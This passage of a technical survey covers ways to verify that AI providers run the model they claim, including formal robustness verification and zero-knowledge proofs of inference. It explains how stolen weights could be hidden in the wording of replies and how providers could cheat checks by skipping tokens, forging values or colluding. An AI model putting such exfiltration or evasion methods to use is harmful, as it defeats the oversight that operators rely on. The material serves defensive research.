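To use the test on ordinary requests, a checker needs the provider's seed and sampling method. Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, so a customer can already check open models by sending greedy requests. But a provider could serve those requests honestly and cheat on the rest. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject.

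*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to weight theft. An intruder who controls a laboratory's servers could smuggle out the weights by encoding them in the wording of ordinary replies. In the proposed design, a separate server logs every prompt, reply and seed, and an isolated machine reruns a random selection. The machine estimates how likely each token was, given the seed and normal rounding differences, and flags tokens whose likelihood is below a threshold.

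With a fixed seed, rounding leaves more than one possible token only about 2% of the time, and then usually just two or three. Choosing between two tokens can carry only one bit of stolen data, compared with about 17 bits for a free choice among 150,000. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what an unchecked service could leak, with a false positive rate below 1%. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one day.

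Their likelihood estimates are imperfect, and about 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens received the highest possible suspicion score, which would cause many false alarms on a busy service. Rinberg and colleagues reduced the problem by also checking whether the token was among the model's top few choices before the random numbers were added.

### Providers that check each other

A customer who can't run the model can hire two providers and compare their answers. If the answers differ, a referee has to find out which provider is wrong without running the whole model.

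Suppose the model performs 1,000 operations, and each of two providers has committed to its intermediate results. The referee compares their commitments for operation 500. If they match, the disagreement began later, and if not, it began there or earlier. The referee keeps halving the remaining range, and after about ten comparisons it finds the first operation where the providers had the same inputs but different outputs. It then carries out that operation and rejects the provider that got it wrong.

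Verde adapts this method to neural networks. It requires honest providers to produce exactly the same bits, because rounding differences could otherwise cause a dispute between them. RepOps solves this, but the customer still pays for two runs. *Verde* puts the total cost at at least twice but less than ten times that of a normal run.

VeriLLM is meant for networks in which anyone can offer computing power. One group of machines produces the reply and commits to the intermediate values, and others check it with a single fast pass. Because most replies are produced honestly, a checker could skip the work and always report a match. VeriLLM therefore requires each checker to commit to its verdict and its own intermediate values, and then to reveal some of those values, at random positions. Each participant puts down a deposit, which it can lose for cheating.

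VeriLLM also makes it hard for a machine to tell whether it is producing a reply or checking one. A single honest checker can start a dispute, which a zero-knowledge proof can settle if necessary. Wang and colleagues show that no participant can expect to gain by being the only one to cheat. This would not deter an attacker willing to lose the deposit to change an important answer.

### Opening part of a committed run

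Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, keep the commitments of a cryptographic proof but check only a small part of the calculation. The protocol has four steps:

1. The model's weights have a published commitment. After running the model, the provider also commits to all the intermediate values.
2. The client picks a random number in the output and asks the provider to open it, together with the weights and values that produced it.
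3. The client repeats this one calculation and compares the result.
4. It then picks one of the values that went into the calculation and checks that in the same way, continuing back through the layers until it reaches the prompt.

Checking isolated points would be less effective than checking a path from output to prompt. Two versions of a model often have nearly identical early layers, so a check there would probably pass even if the provider ran the wrong version. A path always includes the late layers and ends at an input the provider can't change.

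Anchuri and colleagues compared their protocol with zkLLM, a zero-knowledge proof system from 2024, on Llama-2-7B:

| | Opening one path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's time | 5.8 milliseconds to commit | 388.3 seconds to prove |
| Size of the evidence | About 3.4 megabytes | 183 kilobytes |
| Client's time | 12.44 milliseconds | 2.36 seconds |

The guarantee is much weaker than zkLLM's. If a provider changes one number in a layer of 4,096, a random path has at most a one in 4,096 chance of including it. Anchuri and colleagues therefore aim mainly for what they call other-model soundness, which means catching a provider that runs a substantially different model and commits to the values that model actually produced.

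In their experiments, the internal values of Llama-2-7B and its chat version differed at every layer, by an average of about 0.013 in the first block of layers and 0.267 in the last. They also tried to forge intermediate values that would support a false answer, including with gradient descent, the method normally used to train neural networks. In that attack, none of about 3.5 million paths came close to passing.

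A cleverer forgery might still work, and Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating in language models as an open problem. Other-model soundness also covers only models whose outputs differ substantially, so it may not cover a quantised copy that nearly always gives the same answers.

CommitLLM, from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass, is another protocol in which the provider commits first and faces an audit later. It is designed for open models and lets the provider keep using its normal GPU software.

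### Hiding the test from the server

Private inference protocols let a server run a model on a prompt it cannot read. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a server cannot recognise test questions either.

In their basic method, the user inserts three test tokens at random positions in the prompt and adjusts the attention settings so that the test tokens and the real prompt do not affect each other. The server returns the scores for every position. The user then compares the test tokens' scores with the correct ones, which a trusted party computed in advance.

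Pal and colleagues added up the differences between the scores. For the right model, changing the batch size produced a total of at most 10.91. Converting the weights to 8 bits produced a total of at least 3,499, and even a single step of further training produced at least 471. A threshold of 15 to 20 therefore separates honest from dishonest servers in these tests.

A server could still skip part of the prompt. If it leaves out one random token from a 100-token prompt with three test tokens, it has a 97% chance of leaving out a real one and passing. To prevent this, the user can also add one of 100 noise patterns to the real tokens. A small trained program identifies the pattern from the model's output at each position. A server that skipped a token would have to guess the pattern and would have at most a 1% chance of guessing correctly.

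But the program is right only about 99% of the time. If its errors were independent, an honest server would fail on at least one token of a 128-token prompt about 72% of the time. A practical version would need a more accurate program or have to accept some mismatches, which would make cheating easier.

Pal and colleagues tested this method with SIGMA, a protocol that divides the work between two servers. The user splits each number into two random-looking shares. For example, 7 could become 60 and 44, which add up to 7 modulo 97. Neither server learns anything from its own share, but the two could read the prompt if they combined their shares. Generating one token with Llama-2-7B took 22 seconds, compared with 370 for zkLLM. A 100-token reply took about 38 minutes instead of zkLLM's ten hours, which is still far too slow for a chat service.

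*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a two-server protocol that is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA and includes verification. It works even if both servers are malicious, provided they do not collude. A client can use Llama 2 70B with 179 megabytes of local storage, instead of the 140 gigabytes the model would normally take up. The client checks the result using information that the model's owner publishes with the weights.

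These protocols would also have protected the prompts that Dragos found leaking from hosting providers. The hard part is finding two servers whose operators will not collude. Two companies that rent machines from the same cloud provider, or that must obey the same government, may not be independent enough.

### Who needs the weights

| Method | Who needs the weights | What the checker relies on instead of cryptographic soundness |
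|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | The provider and the checker | The checker can reproduce the provider's rounding and chooses which runs to repeat |
| TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR | The provider and the checker | Cheating changes the internal values more than rounding does |
| Token-DiFR and the theft detector | The provider and the checker, who also needs the seed | Rounding rarely changes a token; the theft detector also needs a tamper-proof log and a secure checking machine |
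| Verde | Both providers; the referee needs only those for the disputed operation | At least one provider is honest |
| VeriLLM | The participating machines, each of which may hold only part of the model | At least one checker is honest, and cheating costs more than it gains |
| Opening one path | The provider; the client sees only the weights it opens | Models with different outputs also have different internal values |
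| Hidden test tokens | The server and whoever prepares the correct scores | The server cannot read the prompt; with SIGMA, this means the two servers do not collude |
| Gupta and colleagues' protocol | The servers; the weights are public | The two servers do not collude |

These requirements make most of the methods unsuitable for customers of closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to give their weights to a rival so that the companies can check each other. They could let an auditor use the weights under supervision, but customers would then have to trust the auditor.

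Opening one path comes closest to avoiding this problem, since the client needs only a commitment to the weights. But each check reveals some of them, as Solberg's proofs do. Anchuri and colleagues suggest hiding the opened values with a zero-knowledge layer. They expect this to be much faster than proving the whole run.

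## Formal verification: proving a property of a network for every input in a range

A provider could pass every check in the last three sections and still run a model that fails on the next input. Testing the model reduces this risk, but even a thorough test can miss a failure. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, using a network that reads handwritten digits. They took a picture of an eight and let an attack program change each pixel by up to a tenth of the brightness range. The program took 200 steps from each of ten random starting points, and the network still read the most damaging picture it found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found a picture within the same limits that the network read as a two. A proof of robustness has to cover every picture within those limits.

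### Stating the problem

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, write the two conditions of a specification as a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The verifier has to decide whether, for a network f,

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y.

For the picture of the eight, X contains every picture whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε. Y contains every set of scores in which "eight" scores higher than every other digit. A verifier usually compares "eight" with one other digit at a time. For instance, it proves that the score for "eight" minus the score for "two" is always above zero. It can treat this subtraction as one more layer of the network, so it only has to prove that a single output stays above zero.

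*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. The original system looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. The 45 small networks that could replace the table take up less than three megabytes in total. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

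One rule applies when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone, with the drone's speed at least 980 feet per second and the other aircraft's at least 960. In that situation, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved that all 42 networks they checked obey this rule, in just under eight hours total. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but not at the points in between.

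Another rule failed, and the verifier produced an input on which the network's output differed from the original table. A third rule failed on 35 networks, but it turned out to be too strict because it prohibited a tendency to repeat the previous advice, which the researchers decided was acceptable.

### A proof by hand

The following network has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y:

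h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂

The property to prove is that y is at most 1 for every x between −1 and 1. It is true because y is the absolute value of x, but a program has to work this out from the weights.

The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the range of each number. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This range for y is correct but too wide to prove the property. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 in the first neuron and −1 in the second. Interval bounds allow this because they don't account for both neurons receiving the same x.

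Linear bounds keep the connection to x. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends, so h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2. In the same way, h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

The x cancels out, which proves the property for all the inputs at once.

Splitting the problem into two cases also works. If x is at least 0, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0, then y = −x, which is also at most 1.

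### Bounds for larger networks

Verification tools apply the same ideas to networks with many layers. For interval bounds, the program stores the centre μ and the half-width r of each range. If a layer has weights A and constants b, the new centres are Aμ + b and the new half-widths are |A|r, where |A| is A without its minus signs. The program then applies ReLU to the two ends of each range. Gowal and colleagues point out that this takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

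Linear bounds take more work. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a widely used version called CROWN. Suppose the program knows that a neuron's input z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU changes nothing, and if u is at most 0, it always outputs zero. Only a neuron with l below 0 and u above 0 is undecided, and for that neuron

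αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is the (z + 1)/2 from the hand proof.

CROWN works backwards from the output. At each layer, it replaces every undecided ReLU with its upper or lower line, depending on whether the output rises or falls with that neuron. The result is a linear function of the input, whose extreme values over a box are easy to calculate. To get l and u for each neuron, CROWN first does the same calculation for the earlier layers. It also works for smooth functions such as tanh. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that such bounds are exact at the matrix multiplications and lose accuracy only at the non-linear functions.

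The choice of α can greatly affect the bound. In the small network, the lower lines give y ≥ α₁x − α₂x. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, the lower bound on y is only −1, but if the two are equal, it is 0, which is the exact minimum. Since every α between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound, a program can adjust the values to improve the bound and stop at any time.

Sometimes no choice of α is good enough. Take a network that computes

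y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

for x between −1 and 1. Its output is never above 0.5. Interval bounds give a maximum of 1, and the best linear bounds give 0.75, from (x + 1)/2 − (x − 0.5)/2. If the property is that y is at most 0.6, neither method can prove it, even though it is true.

A verifier that uses only such bounds is *incomplete*. It is fast, but *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) notes that it often returns "unknown". A *complete* verifier always returns a yes or a no if given enough time. Both kinds can be sound, since "unknown" is not a false claim.

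### Branch and bound

Branch and bound, the usual way to make linear bounds complete, combines them with splitting. The program picks an undecided neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is at least 0 and one where it is below 0. It calculates new bounds for each case and splits the case again if the bounds don't settle it. Once every undecided neuron has been split, each remaining case is linear and the program can solve it exactly.

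In the last example, one split at x = 0 is enough to prove the property. If x is below 0, both ReLUs output zero and so does the network. If x is at least 0, the first ReLU outputs x, and using α = 1 for the second gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

In a deep network, the inputs that satisfy a condition like "this neuron's input is at least 0" can form a region with a complicated shape. Plain bound propagation can't use the condition, so it still computes bounds over the whole box. Older verifiers passed each case to a linear programming solver, which can use such conditions but is slow and hard to run on graphics chips.

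*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to include the conditions in the bounds themselves. In the small network from the hand proof, y = x when x is at least 0. A program that still lets x range from −1 to 1 could prove only that y is at least −1. But βx can't be negative when x and β are both at least 0, so y ≥ x − βx, and setting β = 1 gives y ≥ 0. The program adjusts the βs along with the αs, and again every allowed value gives a correct bound. It can also recognise a case that no input satisfies, because the bound then rises without limit.

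Wang and colleagues compared this with an older verifier based on linear programming, using 100 properties for each of three image networks. On one network, the average time per property fell from 2,750 seconds to about six. The resulting tool, α,β-CROWN, has since gained other techniques, including *cutting planes*, which are extra constraints that tighten the bounds. Another, *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), uses the conditions to remove parts of the input region that a case has already ruled out. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the developers' report that Clip-and-Verify can more than halve the running time when proving that a controlled system is stable.

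The choice of which neuron to split first matters a lot, and *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) says that scalability depends crucially on it. Some tools split the input range instead. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits the input range for small problems and neurons for larger networks.

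Branch and bound still gives useful bounds if it is stopped early. Wang and colleagues tested a small digit-reading network on 1,000 pictures. CROWN alone proved robustness for 16.0% of them, taking an average of 0.7 seconds per picture. Adding branch and bound raised this to 69.9% but took an average of 102 seconds. For another 15.8%, the network either misclassified the original picture or was fooled by an attack. The remaining 14% or so had neither a proof nor a counterexample.

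### Giving the problem to a solver

Another approach describes the network as a set of constraints and uses a general-purpose solver to search for a counterexample. For the small network, the constraints are the three equations, the limits on x, and y > 1. If the solver shows that no numbers satisfy all of them, the property holds. Specifications in the annual competition for verification tools also define a counterexample.

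*Mixed-integer programming* handles constraints that are linear except that some variables must be whole numbers. For h₁ = ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, it adds a variable b that can be only 0 or 1:

h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ x, h₁ ≤ b, h₁ ≤ x + 1 − b

If b is 1, these constraints force h₁ to equal x, and if b is 0, they force it to be 0. Solvers usually begin by letting b take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints then limit h₁ to at most (x + 1)/2, which is the upper line from the hand proof. Next, the solver fixes one b after another at 0 or 1, which is also a form of branch and bound. Sälzer and Lange (2022) note in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that this encoding needs limits for every neuron, which are guaranteed to exist only if the specification limits every input.

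Reluplex, the tool Katz and colleagues used on the drone networks, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows them to take values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. For example, to find an x for which the small network's output is at least 0.5, it starts with all the variables at 0.

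1. It raises y to 0.5, and then raises h₁ to 0.5 so that h₁ + h₂ still equals y.
2. Now h₁ doesn't match ReLU(x), because x is still 0. Reluplex raises x to 0.5.
3. The second neuron's input becomes −0.5, so h₂ should be 0, which it already is. Everything fits, and x = 0.5 is the answer.

Reluplex didn't need to split any ReLUs here. It splits a ReLU only after repairing it several times, and on the drone networks, splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. Reluplex solved each of eight simple test problems on those networks within 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial solver using the mixed-integer encoding, solved three and timed out after four hours on each of the other five. But Reluplex uses floating-point numbers for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that rounding errors mean it can't guarantee soundness. Marabou, a later tool from some of the same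 researchers, builds on Reluplex and handles other piecewise-linear functions.

### Why an exact answer can take so long

Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases. Thirty could produce more than a billion cases, and the 300 ReLUs of a drone network could produce about 10⁹⁰. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a complete verifier's worst-case time as proportional to 2ˢ, where s is the number of undecided neurons. Good bounds usually settle most cases early, but they may not do so for every network.

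Katz and colleagues showed that determining exactly whether a counterexample exists, meaning an input in the range that violates the property, is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network. But a method that could always find one quickly would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

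Sälzer and Lange found gaps in the original proof. For example, it didn't show that a counterexample can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. They repaired the proof by using as evidence a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once that list is fixed, the remaining problem is linear and easy to check. They also showed that the problem is already hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

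*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows where the difficulty comes from with a construction that uses many copies of the network from the hand proof. Suppose a teacher wants to divide a class into two teams and separate as many pairs of rivals as possible. Each pupil i gets a number xᵢ between 0 and 1. For each pair of rivals, two neurons calculate ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ), the distance between the two pupils' numbers, and the network adds up these distances. Moving any one pupil's number to 0 or 1, whichever gives the larger total, never lowers the output, so the largest output is the largest number of rival pairs that two teams can separate.

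With three pupils who are all rivals, any division into two groups leaves at least two of them together, so the output can't exceed 2. Linear bounds allow a distance of 1 for each pair, so they prove only that the output is at most 3. A verifier has to check separate cases to prove the limit of 2. For large classes, finding the exact limit is the Max-Cut problem, which is NP-hard, so a verifier that was always fast would also solve Max-Cut quickly.

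Networks built like this have very regular weights, which trained networks don't. But Soltanalian proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that even if random noise changes every weight slightly, no exact verifier can be fast on average for every starting network. The result does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

Verification is easier when a network has few inputs. With two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, each neuron switches between on and off along a line in the plane of inputs. A hundred lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, so only that many of the 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns could need checking. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of inputs and layers. Froese, Grillo and colleagues proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) that, under another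 standard assumption, no method can do much better in the worst case than going through all the regions. This is one reason why a drone controller with five inputs is easier to verify than an image classifier with thousands.

### Training a network to be verifiable

Instead of improving the verifier, developers can train a network that is easier to verify. Gowal and colleagues did this with interval bounds. At each training step, they calculated how low the right label's score and how high the other scores could go for any allowed change to the picture. They then minimised

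L = κ × (error on the original picture) + (1 − κ) × (error on the worst-case scores).

Training on the worst-case scores from the start was unstable, so the researchers began with ordinary training (κ = 1 and ε = 0), then slowly lowered κ to 0.5 and raised ε to its target.

Interval bounds are loose for most networks, but training gave these networks weights for which the bounds were fairly tight. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the method lowered the verified error from 78.22% to 67.96% when each pixel could change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. Verified error counts every picture that the network gets wrong or that the verifier can't prove robust, so the network was proven to label only about 32% of the pictures correctly under every allowed change.

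Networks trained this way are usually less accurate on ordinary images, and later methods try to reduce this loss of accuracy. SABR calculates interval bounds only for a small region around an adversarial image that an attack has found. MTL-IBP combines the error from an attack with the error from interval bounds. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), a network learns to imitate a teacher network that resists known attacks, while also training for verifiability. This method gave the best combination so far of accuracy and provable robustness for ReLU networks on several image datasets. For changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, though, it did not significantly help two of the three training methods it was added to.

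Developers can also limit how fast a network's output changes as its input changes. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. If each label's score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, changing a picture by a distance r can lower the right label's score by at most r and raise another label's score by at most r. If the right label leads the runner-up by 0.8, it will stay ahead under any change smaller than 0.4. Computing this guarantee takes almost no computation beyond running the network.

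Measuring the constant of an existing network is harder. A quick estimate multiplies the largest stretch that each layer can cause, but the result can be too high. In the network from the hand proof, each of the two layers can stretch distances by √2, so the estimate is 2, but the true constant is 1. Calculating the constant exactly is also hard. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, proved that deciding whether the constant reaches a given value is NP-complete even for one simple class of networks with a single hidden layer.

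Developers therefore build the limit into the design by using layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), one such design, SortNet, does particularly well on CIFAR-10 for changes of 8/255 but is less competitive for smaller ones.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from an unmodified network. The new classifier adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. The guarantee applies to this classifier rather than to the original network. Because the method only needs to run the network, it works for networks of any size or design.

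A small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the vote much. Suppose the noise in each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the network gives the winning label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. The worst possible network for this picture would have a flat boundary between the labels, at right angles to the change. Even then, after a change of distance r, the winning label's share would still be at least

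Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. This stays above one half as long as r is less than R = σΦ⁻¹(p), so the smoothed classifier gives the same label within that distance. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.32.

Nobody can run the network on every possible noisy copy, so researchers estimate p from a sample. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, p could still be a little below 1, but if it were below 99.31%, the chance of that result would be less than 0.1%. Using 99.31% for p gives an R of about 0.62, with 99.9% confidence. On a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, this covers changing a single pixel by 0.62, or all 784 pixels of a small digit picture by about 0.022 each.

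The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the sample was misleading and the certificate is wrong. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier. If a service calculates a certificate from 1,000 noisy copies but answers customers with a single run of the original network, the certificate does not cover those answers.

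## Is cryptographic proof cheap enough to use?

A developer can verify a property of a network once, before release, so it may not matter much if the verifier takes a day. A proof of inference, however, adds to the cost of every answer it covers. Proving a 1,024-token request to a very large language model now takes less than a cent's worth of GPU time, but that is still 70 to 95 times as much as running the model normally. An evaluator with a thousand test questions can afford that, but a company that wanted to prove all its answers would need at least 70 more GPUs for every one it already uses.

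### Published speeds from 2024 to 2026

The figures for FlashProve and for Sable, Solberg's system, come from Solberg. Xia and colleagues collected the others from the developers' own reports.

| System and date | Model | Hardware | Tokens | Number format | Published speed | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama 2 13B | One A100 | 2,048 | Fixed-point, field of about 256 bits | 803 seconds per pass | 0.39 s |
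| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2 (124M) | Server processor | About 32 | Field of about 256 bits | 21.8 seconds per pass | 0.68 s |
| DeepProve, 2026 | GPT-2 (124M) | Server processor | Varies | 12-bit integers, field of about 256 bits | Up to 174 tokens a minute | 0.34 s |
| DeepProve, 2026 | Gemma 3 (270M) | Server processor | Varies | 12-bit integers, field of about 256 bits | Up to 86 tokens a minute | 0.70 s |
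| zkAgent, by November 2026 | GPT-2 (124M) | Server processor | 512 | Not given | 0.30 seconds per generated token | 0.30 s |
| Attestable, by November 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | One H100 | Not given | 8-bit integers | 53 tokens a second | 0.019 s |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick (400B, 17B active) | One H100 | 24 requests of 1,024 | 4-bit weights, 64-bit field | 111 tokens a second | 0.009 s |
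| Sable, November 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 8-bit weights, 31-bit field | 92.5 seconds per proof | 0.023 s |

In 2024, zkLLM proved a pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. zkGPT, DeepProve and zkAgent followed, using ordinary processors and much smaller models of at most 270 million parameters. DeepProve and zkAgent both prove a complete reply at once.

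Attestable's system would be much faster than these, but its speed figure comes from the vendor's own blog. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* gives a reason for caution about published numbers in the field. It describes two published figures, 0.6 and 0.008, accompanied by a comment that put their ratio at 1,000 when it is 75.

The rows are hard to compare because the models differ widely in size. Solberg adjusts for this by dividing the proving time by the number of tokens and by the number of parameters used per token. The result is 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for zkLLM, 0.56 for FlashProve and 0.48 to 0.75 for Sable on Qwen2.5-32B. The same calculation gives about 0.6 for Attestable. The three newest systems are therefore much closer in speed than they appear in the table, although they ran on different chips.

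The systems also differ in what they prove and how they count tokens. zkLLM and FlashProve hide the weights, but Sable does not. FlashProve's speed figure counts the tokens in the prompt, while zkAgent's counts only generated tokens. Xia and colleagues had to infer zkGPT's token count of 32 from its matrix dimensions. They also warn that the systems differ in security level.

Some published proving times are estimates. *NanoZK* gives about two minutes for GPT-2 with 12 machines working in parallel, but its GPU program is unfinished, so this figure applies an assumed speedup to part of the time measured on a CPU. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns proofs about training, adds up the times of separately measured operations. It also reports that proving could take up to 70 times as long when other people were using the same GPU.

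Overheads are also hard to compare, because they depend on how fast the model runs without a proof. Sable's overhead for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, is only 17-fold, mainly because Solberg's own software generates text very slowly with this model, at 201 milliseconds per token. Compared with prefill alone, which that software handles better, the overhead is 41-fold.

Xia and colleagues reran two of the older systems. DeepProve proved 57 tokens a minute, compared with the 64 its developers report for the same setting. The public version of zkLLM would have taken about 25 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model, nearly twice the published time for a 13-billion-parameter model. Their test used a different version of the code and a slower type of A100, so it doesn't show that the original figure was wrong.

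### How FlashProve reaches its speed

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company's Frontier Red Team built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. According to Constantin, the only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve processes 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds when running full batches.

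Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, attributes this speed to three engineering choices:

1. **The prover works only on the experts that the model uses.** The commitment covers all 400 billion parameters, but the amount of proving depends on the roughly 17 billion that are active for each token. A dense model with 400 billion parameters would need about 25 times as many multiplications per token.
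2. **It proves finished requests in batches.** The prover processes all their text in parallel, as in prefill. A single 1,024-token request takes about 59 seconds. A batch of 24 takes about 223 seconds, so the prover handles 24 times as much text in less than four times as long.
3. **It streams the weights from the server's ordinary memory.** At 4 bits each, the weights take up about 200 gigabytes, while the H100 has only 80. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, explains that FlashProve sends them to the GPU in segments about the size of a layer. The server needs about 290 gigabytes of memory but only one GPU.

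Larger batches increase speed only slightly. A batch of 64 requests raises it from 111 to 123 tokens a second, but that setting is unreliable on 80-gigabyte cards, according to the project's guide.

Before proving anything, the provider spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights. Customers download 6.5 megabytes once for each commitment. Solberg reports that one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, because it also has to keep the weights hidden. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, which a single GPU would need almost five years to prove. A service with a thousand GPUs would need a new commitment about every two days.

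Each request also comes with an 18.78-megabyte proof, thousands of times larger than the text of a 1,024-token request, which is about four kilobytes. Checking the proof takes 17 seconds with 24 processor threads or 21 seconds with one, and requires no GPU. That is fast enough for an audit, but producing and checking a proof together take more than a minute, which is too long for software that has to act on an answer immediately.

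### What the speed includes

FlashProve's rate of 111 tokens a second includes prompt tokens, which can make up most of the total. It confirms generated text much more slowly. By default, each proof checks one output token, so a full batch confirms 24 output tokens in 223 seconds, or about one every nine seconds. Confirming a 500-token reply this way would take 500 proofs and about 77 minutes of GPU time. An optional, looser check of the whole reply avoids using this much GPU time.

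The limit of 1,024 tokens per request, or roughly 750 English words, rules out most long documents and conversations. Short texts also need less computation per token to prove, because attention accounts for only a small part of it at this length.

FlashProve's integer version of the model comes from weights that another group had already reduced to 4 bits. On two sets of text, the integer version's most likely next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. Solberg notes that FlashProve's developers did not run the model on standard tests of knowledge or reasoning, so it is unclear how much these differences affect answer quality.

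FlashProve also does not check random sampling, so a customer who wants the stricter guarantee has to accept the most likely token every time. This suits multiple-choice tests, but many services sample at random to vary their replies.

### Longer texts and complete replies

Sable proves complete replies, and its check of random sampling adds almost nothing to the proving time. It also handles longer texts than FlashProve. Proving a 4,096-token text takes 92.5 seconds, and proving a 16,384-token text takes 398 seconds. Proving four separate 4,096-token texts together takes less time, 253 seconds, because attention requires fewer comparisons when the text is split up.

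Memory was the limit in Solberg's tests, where a text of about 32,000 tokens exhausted the GPU's 96 gigabytes, as did a batch of eight 4,096-token texts. Proofs for Qwen2.5-32B range from 135 to 346 mebibytes (a mebibyte is slightly more than a megabyte), several times the size of FlashProve's. Checking each one takes 19 to 40 seconds on one processor core.

As a remedy, Solberg proposes recursion, in which a second, shorter proof shows that the first one is valid. Solberg estimates that the first layer would add about 10% to the proving time. The main part built so far proves the hash calculations.

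How much proving time a mixture-of-experts model saves depends on the rest of the design. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses about a tenth as many parameters per token as Qwen2.5-32B, but Sable takes 84.7 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens, only 8% less than for Qwen2.5-32B. The work of proving attention and committing to all 30.5 billion weights doesn't shrink when fewer experts are active. Per active parameter, Sable's proofs for Qwen3-30B-A3B take 6 to 11 times as long as FlashProve's for Maverick.

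Sable's overhead is 41 to 50 times relative to Solberg's own integer software, but about 90 times relative to SGLang running the model with 8-bit floating-point numbers. FlashProve's developers used a similar baseline, vLLM running Maverick at 8-bit precision on eight H100s, and found a per-GPU overhead of about 72 times across their runs and 94 times at the heaviest load. Two separate teams therefore found nearly the same overhead against well-tuned software.

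### Where the proving time goes

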